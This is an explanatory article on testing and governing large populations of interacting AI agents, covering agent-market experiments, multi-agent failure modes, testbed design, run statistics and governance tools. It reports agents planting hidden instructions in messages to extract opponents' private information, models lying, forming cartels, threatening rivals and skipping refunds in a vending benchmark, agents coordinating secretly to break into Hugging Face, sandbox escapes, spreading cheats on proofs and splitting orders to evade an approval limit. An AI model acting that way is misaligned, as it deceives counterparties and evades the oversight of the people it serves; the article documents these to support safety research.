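# Evaluating many interacting AI agents before they are deployed at scale

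## Interacting AI agents and what evaluating them means

An AI agent is an AI model that has tools and a goal and takes many steps without a person approving each one. It can search the web, edit files, send messages or spend money. Companies now run agents in teams, and agents that act for different people and firms have started to interact in markets, chatrooms and shared code repositories. Multi-agent evaluation is the study of how agents behave when they affect one another. Most safety tests still cover one model at a time, and researchers disagree about how much anyone can learn about large groups of agents before those groups are in wide use.

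Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade belongings for them in December 2025. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each employee for a few minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what price. The answers became the instructions for that employee's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office's messaging system without asking the employees for approval. They made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

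Each employee was a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and their market was a multi-principal system, in which agents of different principals meet. A single-principal system consists of several agents that one person or organisation runs. One Anthropic engineer, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 the task of designing an operating system, and the model directed more than 1,000 subagents for eight days. That engineer could have stopped all thousand, and they were all working on the same job. In a market the agents want different things, and usually nobody has the authority to stop them all. (Anthropic did have it, in its own office, which makes Project Deal a rather tame example.)

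Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, only one of them for real goods. In two of the runs, it randomly assigned each employee's agent either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent got $38 for the same bike from the same buyer. Across all items that sold more than once, an Opus seller received $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, at a median price of $12. The employees did not notice the difference, and rated the fairness of both models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. A tester who looked only at the Haiku agent, and checked that it followed instructions and stayed polite, would have had no reason to object, because the loss depended on which agents it traded with.

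### One agent, an assembled system, an open population

Before calling an agent evaluated, a tester has to know which model it runs on, which tools, permissions and instructions it has, what kinds of tasks it will be given in use, and how often it does something unacceptable on a fair sample of those tasks. If the agent will deal with other agents, the tester also needs to know which ones, because good results with copies of itself may be a poor guide to how it deals with an unfamiliar agent.

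A tester can list the parts of an assembled system, such as a company's team of coding agents, but also needs to map which agents can send messages to which others, which files and memory they share, and which agents take orders from which. The tester then has to run the whole system many times, because the same agents can produce different outcomes on different runs. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 2,346 for the 69 agents in Anthropic's market and 499,500 for a thousand subagents. Each employee's agent in that market could use either of two models, so there were 2⁶⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁰) possible assignments of models, of which Anthropic tried three.

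So testers sample. In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to trade books, and the researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The French technology site Clubic gives some of the figures in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*. Of the 201 employees' agents, half were told to be ruthless and half to care also that everybody went home with a book. The ruthless instructions added 0.02 points on the researchers' score, and running on Opus instead of Haiku added 0.12. The comparison is informative because the participants stayed the same while one factor changed. The result is about those agents, though, and a market that included next year's model would be a new system to test.

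An agent population is all the agents that can affect one another in a given setting, whoever runs them, and an open population has no fixed list of members. The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about* describes a 2026 chatroom discussion among fourteen agents whose owners, technology founders and investors, were having dinner in New York. The organiser knew which agents would take part, limited the chat to 30 minutes and banned links. Moltbook, a message board for AI agents that went viral in February 2026, has an open population. Agents come and go, their owners switch them to new models, and some owners may have built theirs to exploit the others. Clubic reports that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between agents from a competition at MIT, and that one of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages that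 pushed opponents to give away private information. That tactic might never appear in a test where all the agents come from one cooperative developer.

Here "evaluated" has to mean something weaker. The tester would need to know the rules of entry and interaction, the range of populations that might form under them (which models, in what proportions, how many of them hostile), and how the agents adapt to one another. They would also need evidence that behaviour stays within acceptable limits across that range, and a way to detect when the real population has moved outside it, which cannot be finished before deployment. Probably nobody can yet describe the range for the open internet, let alone test across it.

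### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among interacting AI agents by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that all want the same outcome. Researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to make way for emergency vehicles by pulling to the right, as drivers do in the United States, and another to pull to the left, as in India. Either rule works if everybody follows it. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The researchers deliberately trained the models to follow conflicting rules, so the figure doesn't indicate how often this would happen on real roads. But the example clearly shows that two agents can fail together even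 when each would drive correctly in its own country.

They use "conflict" broadly, to mean any outcome among agents with different goals where another outcome would leave at least one agent better off and none worse off. This includes wars and overfishing. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 language models tested kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time. Those models are now several generations old, and the figure may well have changed.

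Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted algorithms that set prices in response to competitors and other data, and margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations. The software was far simpler than today's agents. Hammond and colleagues point out that collusion can arise without any developer intending it, because a system that learns from profit may learn on its own that colluding is profitable.

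They expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating. For conflict and collusion they are less hopeful, because there the agents' own aims pull against the outcome that people want, and more capable agents may pursue those aims more effectively. Seven risk factors can lead to any of these failures, largely whatever the agents' incentives:

- Information asymmetries: agents hold private information, which makes room for deception and failed bargains.
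- Network effects: a small change in some agents, or in who is connected to whom, alters the behaviour of the whole group. Correlated failure, in which many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, a context or an environment, belongs here.
- Selection pressures: training, and the choices of users and firms, favour agents with undesirable traits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another fall into feedback loops, as trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.
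- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss deals that would help everyone, while agents that can may use the power for threats.
- Emergent agency: a group acquires goals or capabilities that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents open new routes of attack, for instance when an attacker spreads a harmful task over several agents that would each refuse the whole.

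Much of evaluating interacting agents concerns composition, the question of whether a property that each agent has, such as safety, also holds for the group. If it always did, testing each agent alone would be enough. Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that does not appear when each agent is tested alone.

### What developers test now

Pre-deployment evaluation is testing that informs the decision whether to release a system. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues complained that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, found little change in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. He wrote it in August 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents had coordinated through a hidden message board to break into Hugging Face. By his account, the system cards in which developers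 publish their tests of new models contain one multi-agent evaluation, Vending-Bench Arena, plus some basic tests of multi-agent capability in the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

Some of Anthropic's system cards do include tests of several agents working together. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on multi-agent search, in which one model directs others. The card for Opus 4.6 reports that a team of agents scored 86.57% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, against 83.73% for the best single agent. These tests measure whether a team working for one principal gets more done, not whether it does harm, and they involve no agents from outside the team.

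Vending-Bench Arena comes closer. It is a testbed, a reusable environment with tasks and measures for comparing different agents. In the original Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business; in the Arena, several models run rival ones. Anderson reports that Claude models there lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and left refunds unpaid, and that Anthropic traced this conduct to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When the company left these out of the training of Opus 4.8, the conduct disappeared, but it returned in a later model. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes how Opus 5 set a record on the benchmark while it fabricated supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting prices truthfully and paying its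 refunds, though it did join price cartels. The instructions push the models towards ruthlessness, so these results don't predict how they would run a real shop. They do show that the conduct depends on training and that a developer can find it before release. The Arena still tests only an assembled system with a few known members.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, both from September, open with the model's capacity to help with weapons, its skill at AI research and hacking, and its answers to harmful requests. The agentic safety summary for Opus 5.5 covers how the model behaves in a coding tool and when it operates a computer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, was tested in more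 than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment in which agents can act without affecting real systems. The model used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, down from 39% for Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR also tested the model before release.

Those sandbox figures describe one model's behaviour, and even for one model their external validity, the degree to which a test result holds in real use, is uncertain. Tests of groups will have the same weakness. The 5.2 models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being evaluated, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

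Researchers elsewhere have built more multi-agent tests than the cards suggest. A 2025 literature survey, with references up to April of that year, counted 32 papers. Its compiler took the first 500 Google Scholar results, used OpenAI's o1 model to cut them to 85, and read those by hand to select 29; reference lists and colleagues supplied three more. Of the 32 papers, 26 measured miscoordination, roughly half measured conflict and five measured collusion. All five used party games such as Avalon and Werewolf, in which deceiving other players is part of the rules. Such games can show that an agent is able to collude, but not whether it would do so unasked in a market. Three papers dealt with persuasion, one with autonomy and one with AI research, while most of the other dangers on developers' usual lists had no multi-agent test. The count of 32 is surely too low by now, because one person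 did the sorting, the search would have missed work that appeared only on blogs, and the field has grown since. The shortage of realistic collusion tests is more informative than the total.

### Four views

People who accept this picture still disagree about what to do. Some would test first, putting populations of agents into closed testbeds to learn how they fail, then using the results to decide what to deploy and how. Others expect open populations to behave in ways that no test can anticipate, and would govern them during operation through agent infrastructure, meaning shared systems outside the agents such as identity, reputation and payment protocols. Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* for designing agent markets so that people can steer them. Others would rely on making single agents safe. They think that if each agent is trustworthy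 and engineers limit its access as they would for any other software, the population needs little separate testing. Still others would delay deployment at scale until someone knows how to evaluate such populations.

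## The case that agent populations can be tested before mass deployment

People who want to test first point out that groups of AI agents are unusually easy to experiment on. Anthropic could rerun its employees' book market with different agents, which an economist cannot do with last year's housing market. An experiment can also use the same agents that a company plans to release, whereas simulations of human societies have to use stand-ins for people. The experiments also reveal group behaviour that nobody wrote into them. According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on mathematical conjectures in a study it published in September 2026. Some found a way to cheat within an hour and passed it on, while others audited the false proofs and warned the rest.

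Rohin Shah, who directs Google DeepMind's research on AGI safety and alignment, thinks the main problem is that hardly anybody does this work. Heaven (2026), in *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact*, quotes him as saying there "just isn't really a field of research for multi-agent safety yet". Shah worries about agents that work without human oversight and follow instructions from other agents, because a group of them may be able to do things that no single agent can, just as human institutions can do things that no single person can. In June 2026 he thought it would be a few more months before there were enough agents in the economy for the risks to become a real concern, and he wanted to get ahead of them.

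If so few people have tried to study large groups of agents, the lack of good predictions so far is weak evidence that prediction is impossible. The view also doesn't require anyone to predict everything. Epidemiologists cannot say who will catch flu next winter, yet their models help them choose between vaccination plans. Similarly, a tester might not know which agents will form a price cartel, or when, but could still find that cartels are common under one set of market rules and rare under another.

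### The funding call of June 2026

On 11 June 2026 Google DeepMind, the philanthropic foundation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, offered up to $10 million for research on how large groups of agents behave. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supported them. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind expects that millions of agents from different organisations will soon negotiate and trade with one another, and argues that nobody has the tools to predict or measure what they will do together. The funding call also serves Schmidt Sciences' Science of Trustworthy AI programme, led by James Fox.

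The funders want work in four areas:

- Sandboxes and testbeds: virtual marketplaces, simulated ecosystems and workflows that span several organisations.
- The science of agent networks: how the traits of individual agents produce outcomes for the whole population, how networks fail or become volatile, and how to detect dangerous properties that belong to the group. In Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks*, the funders single out "collective agents", groups that pursue a coherent goal which nobody could have predicted from the members.
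- Agent infrastructure: stress tests of the protocols for identity, reputation and commitments.
- Oversight and control: methods to monitor populations already in use and to limit the harm they do together.

The last two areas are as useful to people who would rather govern agents while they run as to people who want to test them before deployment. The funders still put testbeds first because, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Guidance on Research Areas* explains, progress in the other areas is hard to evaluate or compare without them. A reputation system for agents is software like any other, so it makes sense to find out how agents cheat it before millions of them depend on it.

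The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* divides the grants into two tiers. Tier 1 pays up to $300,000 for exploratory projects and pilot studies, and Tier 2 pays between $300,000 and $1 million for larger or collaborative projects. $10 million would cover 33 Tier 1 grants or ten Tier 2 grants of the maximum size. Universities and other non-profits can lead a project, but companies can only join as partners. Applications closed on 8 August, and decisions are due in autumn 2026. Each project lasts one or two years, so most of the results will arrive well after the few months that Shah mentioned.

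### What the funders ask of a testbed

Researchers have so far mostly used simplified games and simulated social settings. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* calls for populations of agents that run on the strongest current models and interact over long periods, with realistic tools, memory, budgets and communication channels. It lists five properties that a testbed should have.

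A test environment should be scalable, with a realistic number of agents and a realistic variety of tools and knowledge. It should be high-fidelity, so that its agents behave as frontier agents do. It should be externally valid, which the funders define modestly: researchers should be able to say under which conditions of real use they would and would not trust its results. It should be safe, so that people can study dangerous group behaviour without letting it spread outside the test. And it should be reproducible, because two teams cannot compare their safeguards if they test them in different environments.

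Some of these conflict with each other. Agents with access to the real internet behave more realistically than agents in a closed copy of it, but they can also do more damage. The funders point out that scale conflicts with fidelity, mostly because of cost. A frontier model with tools and a long memory is expensive to run even once, and the expense can grow faster than the number of agents. If every agent in a market posts one message per round and reads everybody else's, 100 agents read 9,900 messages a round and 1,000 agents read 999,000. A researcher with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a small group of realistic agents and a large group of crude ones.

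The funders suggest that smaller, distilled models might stand in for the large ones. Developers train a distilled model to imitate the output of a larger model, and it costs much less to run. A researcher could record how frontier agents trade in a market of 20, train a small model on the records, and check that 20 small models arrive at similar prices and break about as many promises. If they do, the researcher could fill a market of 10,000 with small models. But the check covers only the market of 20. If frontier agents begin to collude only in larger markets, or if collusion takes a skill that the small model lacks, the large simulation will show less collusion than frontier agents would produce. Including some frontier agents among the small ones would help to catch this, at an intermediate cost.

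They would also fund ways to build testbeds from real deployment data and to check them against it. That seems sensible, but it requires somebody to deploy a few agents first. So the view is better understood as an objection to mass deployment before testing than to all deployment.

### Testing an assembled system, step by step

The Gradient Institute in Australia has published two detailed guides to this kind of test, both with government support. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers groups of agents controlled by one organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) adds agents that interact under rules shared by several organisations, or in the open with no common authority.

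One invented example is a retailer with two purchasing agents. The first has to keep products in stock, and the second has to keep money from being tied up in unsold goods. The first orders three months of spare stock, the second delays the orders, and the first starts marking everything as critical. When the second requires the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts. A tester could try to catch this behavior before release.

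They would begin by deciding what counts as part of the system. It includes the two agents, the ordering software and the approval rule, since agents can affect each other through a shared database without exchanging messages. If a supplier answers orders with its own agent, that agent is part of the system too, as Reid and colleagues warn, although the retailer cannot inspect it and may not notice when it changes. The retailer then needs the supplier's help, or has to test against a range of stand-ins for the supplier's agent.

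Next the tester assembles the agents exactly as the company will deploy them, with the same models, prompts, tools, memory, message system, access limits and monitoring. The tester simulates only the customers, suppliers and goods. Reid and colleagues insist on this match because a reworded prompt or one extra tool in effect makes a different agent. They also recommend rewording the prompts on purpose, without changing their meaning. If the group then behaves quite differently, the good result was fragile.

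Testers have to measure the group as well as its members. Each purchasing agent would pass a test of its own targets, so the tester also records the company's profit, how often goods run out, and how many orders fall just below $10,000. These results can be compared with those of a single agent that does both jobs, or of the human team that did them before. Much of the evidence is in the agents' messages to each other. There are usually too many for people to read, so testers often have another language model read them. The 2025 guide recommends checking that model's judgments against those of human readers, and checking again whenever the system changes. The model may also make the same mistakes as the agents. Kim and colleagues, whom the 2026 guide cites, compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the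 time.

The agents then run for many rounds. The $9,999 orders appear only after several moves and countermoves, so no single question to either agent would reveal them. This also happens outside invented examples. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace, OpenAI's model o3 made up a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and from then on every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A test that stopped after the first hour would have recorded o3's false statement but missed the search that followed.

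Ordinary runs may still show very little, so the tester also introduces faults on purpose. They can take an agent offline, delay a reply, garble a message, or have two tools return contradictory results. In another of the guides' examples, about a manufacturer, the tester puts one wrong figure into a demand forecast and adds up what it costs in materials, overtime and transport. They also time how long a human manager takes to trace the problem to that figure. The tester can add hostile agents too. In each test, they check whether the group contains the fault, recovers from it or makes it worse.

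The tester also varies the size and mix of the group. Reid and colleagues advise starting with few agents and a short list of permitted actions, then adding more of both. The earlier guide recommends watching for group sizes at which behaviour changes abruptly. The mix matters because failures can be correlated. If five fraud-detection agents share a model and all miss the same new kind of fraud, a sixth copy adds no protection, but an agent built on a different model might catch it.

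After that, testing moves toward real use in stages. Reid and colleagues describe four: simplified simulations, a sandbox with realistic constraints, a small pilot in real use with extra controls and closer human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. At each stage, testers check their conclusions from the one before, and a mismatch is a reason to stop and investigate. A pilot can also mislead, because the people watching it closely may be compensating for coordination problems that will appear when they leave. The guide describes simulation as the main tool for testing before release, but says that pre-release testing alone cannot give confident assurance about real use.

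Testing is easiest for a company that owns every agent. In a market where different firms' agents meet, no participant can assemble the whole system, though the market's operator might require a session in a shared sandbox before entry. The open internet has no operator to require this, so testers would have to draw sample populations and hope that they resemble the real one. This is why the funders so strongly emphasize knowing when to trust a testbed.

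### How many runs are enough

Because outcomes vary between runs, a single clean run shows little. Suppose a tester wants to show that serious failures, such as price cartels, occur in fewer than 1% of runs. If the true failure rate per run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester needs enough runs that a system with a failure rate of 1% would get through all of them no more than 5% of the time:

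0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Testers need 299 independent runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that an agent population fails in less than 1% of runs. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three divides 3 by the failure rate, here 0.01, and gives 300.

A run with 100 agents working for four hours takes 400 agent-hours. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 300 such runs without a failure, or 120,000 agent-hours. If one run fails, the tester needs 473 runs in total to support the same claim. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, or 1.2 million agent-hours. These totals cover only one configuration, so a new model or a new set of market rules requires a new set of runs.

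Each run counts as one independent trial, however many agents it contains. The 100 agents in a run read the same messages and react to one another, so one bad idea can reach all of them, and a cartel is an outcome of the market as a whole. Three clean runs are therefore only three trials, which are compatible, at the same 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63%.

A market that never closes has six four-hour periods a day, so even a 1% failure rate per period would mean a failure about every 17 days. The 1% figure also applies only to the simulated market. To allow for the difference between simulation and real use, Reid and colleagues propose multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which is larger the less the tester trusts the simulation. When no run has failed, this gives zero whatever the factor, so the tester should multiply the upper limit on the failure rate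 instead. With a factor of five, the 1% limit becomes 5%.

Reid and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can require a prohibitive amount of computing. But the calculations above are for the hardest task, showing that something almost never happens. Comparisons require much less computing. If a market fails in 40% of runs without a safeguard and in 20% with it, about 80 runs of each give the tester an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That comes to 64,000 agent-hours, and fewer if the effect is larger. For rare failures, the 2025 guide recommends introducing faults and hostile agents rather than endlessly repeating ordinary runs. A tester who puts a hostile agent into every run soon learns how it affects the market, but not how often such agents will appear.

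Testing before release is a good way to find common failures and choose between safeguards. Its defenders should probably not promise that it can certify a large population of agents as safe, because it is poorly suited to that.

### Whether $10 million is enough

At $8.33 per agent-hour, 120,000 agent-hours would use up the largest grant in the call and leave nothing for salaries. Heaven noted that the whole $10 million is far smaller than the budgets of Google DeepMind's own research teams, and asked Shah and Fox what it could achieve. Shah answered that the aim is to get research going outside the companies, because academics can look far into the future and do work that isn't a priority in industry.

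In their call, the funders also say they expect market forces to solve some of these problems but not others, and they ask applicants to explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve theirs. A company has good reason to test its own team of agents, because it bears the losses when they fail. It has much less reason to build a testbed that its rivals can also use, or to study harm to people who are not its customers. A few hundred thousand dollars can achieve a lot in these areas, because laboratories with larger budgets can use any method or testbed that a university team publishes.

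This is a good answer for methods but a weaker one for test runs, because running a population of frontier agents requires computing power and model access that the laboratories control. Google DeepMind says that no single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone. No lab could supply the whole population either, because a realistic market would have to include its competitors' agents, preferably before their release. The call can pay academics to build such a market, but it does not oblige any developer to supply its agents.

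## The case that agent populations must be governed while they run

People who want to govern agents while they run expect any test result to start going out of date soon after the test, even if every developer supplied its agents and the resulting market ran 300 times without a failure. In an open population, agents join and leave after the test. The agents also adapt to one another, so even a fixed set may behave differently in its third month than in its first week. In practice, no tester has all the agents, because their owners don't have to supply them. On this view, safety has to come largely from the rules and shared systems around the agents, which can stay the same as the population changes.

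### How good the argument is

How quickly a test goes out of date depends on how often the agents change. If each owner in a market changes something about their agent once every 60 days on average, at random times, 11% of the agents will differ from the tested ones after a week and 63% after 60 days. Many of those changes won't matter, but the tester cannot know which ones matter without running the test again. A company with a closed system mostly avoids this problem because it decides when its agents change and can repeat its tests before each change. It loses that control only when a developer updates a rented model without notice or a supplier's agent takes part.

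Adaptation is harder to avoid. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back. Ten keep fishing and come home with a catch, so fewer captains have a reason to obey the next warning. An inspector who had tested the captains one by one would have found 90% of them well behaved, but that figure might have been accurate for only one morning. Agents inside a company also adapt, but the company can observe this by simulating as many rounds as it likes. Adaptation in a closed system is therefore no reason to rely less on testing.

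The claim that no tester has access to all the agents is false for a closed system but hard to dispute for an open one. *Virtual Agent Economies* points out that when many people and organisations control the agents, perhaps nobody can see the state of the whole system. A market's operator, for example, sees the deals made in that market but not what the same agents agree to elsewhere.

Together, these steps establish that a test of an open population eventually stops being valid. Showing that rules do any better requires a further premise, that a rule will work on agents nobody has seen before. Some rules plausibly will. If a market holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive, a seller can't take the money without delivering, whatever model it runs on. Other rules depend heavily on which agents take part. A limit on messages per minute may restrain today's agents but not agents that pack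 more into each message.

### Markets by design and markets by accident

*Virtual Agent Economies* uses "sandbox economy" for any set of linked digital markets where agents trade. This is looser than the usual sense of a sandbox, because the markets need not be sealed off from the ordinary economy. Sandbox economies differ in their origin (somebody designed them, or they emerged as people adopted agents) and in their permeability, which is how much events inside them affect the ordinary economy and vice versa. Anthropic designed its office market, and only one of its four runs was permeable, the run for real goods, in which folding bikes changed hands. If nobody acts, the default is an accidental and highly permeable economy, which in practice means that agents take part in the ordinary economy.

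Permeability is the part that people can control, but no one can control it alone. A bank that keeps agents away from its accounts achieves little if other banks let them in. This is a problem for the governance view, because the lack of any governor who controls all access resembles the complaint that no tester has all the agents.

The market designs try to steer agents through what they can earn. In one, each user's agent receives the same amount of a special currency and bids for shared resources, such as computing power or an early place in a queue. If two assistants try to book the same hotel room, one can give way for a payment and spend it on something its user cares about more. The auction is fair, by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's test, if no user would swap their purchases and leftover currency for anyone else's. The separate currency also partly protects people's savings from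 fast trading among agents. But equal budgets don't make agents equally good at bidding, so the employees whom Haiku represented in Anthropic's market might still have done worse. "Mission economies" would instead pay agents for progress on a public goal. This idea is more speculative because, by the paper's own account, mission-oriented policy has yet to produce results in many areas where people have proposed it.

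*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written three months later by a team including four of the same researchers, goes further. It argues that general intelligence might first appear in a network of limited agents instead of in one model. For example, one agent could find a company's filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse the trend, and a fourth direct them and write a report that none could have produced alone. Since such a network could emerge without anyone deciding to build it, the paper proposes four layers of defence: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, live monitoring, and outside regulation. Agents would have to meet the standards before entering, so the proposal still requires some testing beforehand.

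The layers help only if they miss different events. If each of the four misses one harmful event in ten, and the misses are independent, one event in 10,000 gets past them all. If all four rely on the same language model to recognise trouble, as many as one in ten could get past. Kim and colleagues found that different models also tend to make the same mistakes, which suggests that the true figure would be well above one in 10,000.

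Speed is another reason to build controls into the market. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, argue that supervision has to become continuous because periodic human checks cannot keep up with machine decisions. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three tiers of oversight. Automated monitors check every transaction and flag anomalies, a second automated system can freeze an account while it gathers the records, and human experts review only the cases that are new, complicated or costly.

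*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares governing agents to road safety. Model training changes the agent, as driver training changes the driver, while infrastructure works like traffic lights and speed cameras, which apply to whoever is driving. The paper divides agent infrastructure into tools for attributing actions to somebody, tools for shaping how agents deal with each other, and tools for detecting and repairing harm. It also observes that a company that can review and undo its own agents' actions benefits at once, even if nobody else does the same, whereas an identifier for agents is useless until other parties recognise it. The tools that a closed company can adopt alone are therefore easier to introduce, but an open population most needs those that require everybody's agreement.

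### When an agent cheats

Suppose an agent takes payment for 500 office chairs and no chairs arrive.

Linking each agent to a legal owner gives the buyer somebody to sue. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to carry an unforgeable cryptographic identifier, listed in a central directory and tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. Agents created by other agents would need one too. Chan and colleagues note that the owner's name need not be public. The directory could disclose it only to authorised parties, as a licence plate registry does. The buyer can recover money only if someone verifies owners, markets turn away agents without an identifier, and a court can reach the owner.

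*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing unregistered agents through the company that supplies them. An investigator plants a distinctive phrase, or an idea that survives rewording, in text the agent will read, and the supplier searches its records for it. On real agents, planted phrases gave near-perfect detection when nobody tried to evade it, and planted ideas still worked against deliberate evasion. But the method needs the supplier's help, so it can't trace a model that a fraudster runs on their own computers.

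A seller's reputation protects later buyers. A marketplace could sign a digital certificate for each completed sale, which the seller keeps and shows to later buyers. They can check the signature, but it is useful only if they trust the marketplace. When the seller fails to deliver the chairs, the marketplace revokes its certificates and other agents refuse to deal with it. This penalizes the seller only if it wants to trade again and a new identity is hard to get. Otherwise, it can return under another name or create fifty agents that vouch for one another. Some systems therefore ask for proof that a distinct person stands behind each account. BrightID infers this from a person's connections to people it has already verified, and Worldcoin scans the person's iris. Neither method would catch a seller that delivers honestly for a year, then takes payment for its largest order and disappears.

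A commitment device would have protected this buyer's money. The buyer pays into an account that neither side controls, and a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, releases the payment when the chairs arrive. It is easy to check that chairs have arrived, but not that a legal opinion or a piece of software meets the order, and Tomašev and colleagues would have an AI judge decide. That judge becomes an obvious target, because a seller could hide instructions to it in the delivered work, as the MIT competitor hid instructions in its messages to opponents.

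They also suggest a bond, a deposit that an agent forfeits if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. If cheating gains the seller *g*, and the overseer catches a cheat with probability *p*, a bond *B* makes cheating unprofitable when

*pB* > *g*

Suppose the seller can gain $2,000 by passing off cheap chairs as good ones, and the overseer catches one case in four. The bond then has to exceed $8,000 to deter cheating. If the overseer also wrongly condemns one honest seller in a hundred, a $9,000 bond costs honest sellers an average of $90 a sale, and small sellers may be unable to raise the deposit. The bond also works only if whoever controls the agent stands to lose the money, which isn't true of a hijacker who takes over somebody else's agent.

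A circuit breaker slows or halts a market when some measure passes a limit, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group's grab for a scarce resource. It would probably miss the chairs, but it would matter if hundreds of sellers learned the chair trick on the same afternoon. Tomašev and colleagues propose a graded response, from higher fees and rate limits for the fastest agents to a pause in all nonessential activity until somebody has worked out what went wrong. A circuit breaker needs live data, a limit that separates trouble from a busy day, and the power to stop agents and any tasks they have passed to agents elsewhere.

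Agents may also learn to stay just below a fixed limit, as the purchasing agent did with its $9,999 orders. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore keep changing the limits and keep them secret, as auditors do with their triggers. But honest traders cannot plan around a rule they cannot see, and outside researchers cannot check whether it is any good.

### What exists in late 2026

Few of these systems seem ready for agents that deal with strangers. Agents have shared ways to communicate, notably Google's Agent2Agent protocol and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects them to tools and data, but a shared protocol doesn't establish whom an agent works for or make it pay its debts. On many services, ordinary log-ins and banks' identity checks tie an agent to its user, but in January 2025 Chan and colleagues found no comparable system for dealings between agents. At the end of that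 year, Tomašev and colleagues said many of their own proposals were not yet fully developed in practice.

More recent descriptions are no more encouraging. Franklin and Rachman (2026) open *Q&A*, an October interview with the philosopher Christian List, by remarking that the era of agents has arrived without its governance. In November, Bariach and Law compared agents to boats in waters with no harbourmaster, fines or reputations. These are general judgments by people who want more governance, not a survey of what firms have installed.

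ARIA, one of the funders of the June call, is paying for some of the missing parts through its *Scaling Trust* programme. The programme funds open-source tools that let agents negotiate and verify each other's work, theory that might one day support guarantees, and an Arena to test both. Schmidt Sciences summarises its aim as letting agents enter into secure "contracts" without an intermediary. According to the call for proposals *ARIA Scaling Trust*, the wider initiative has nearly £50 million in funding.

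Circuit breakers are the exception. They have been in daily use for years, on stock exchanges.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff at the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already falling, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

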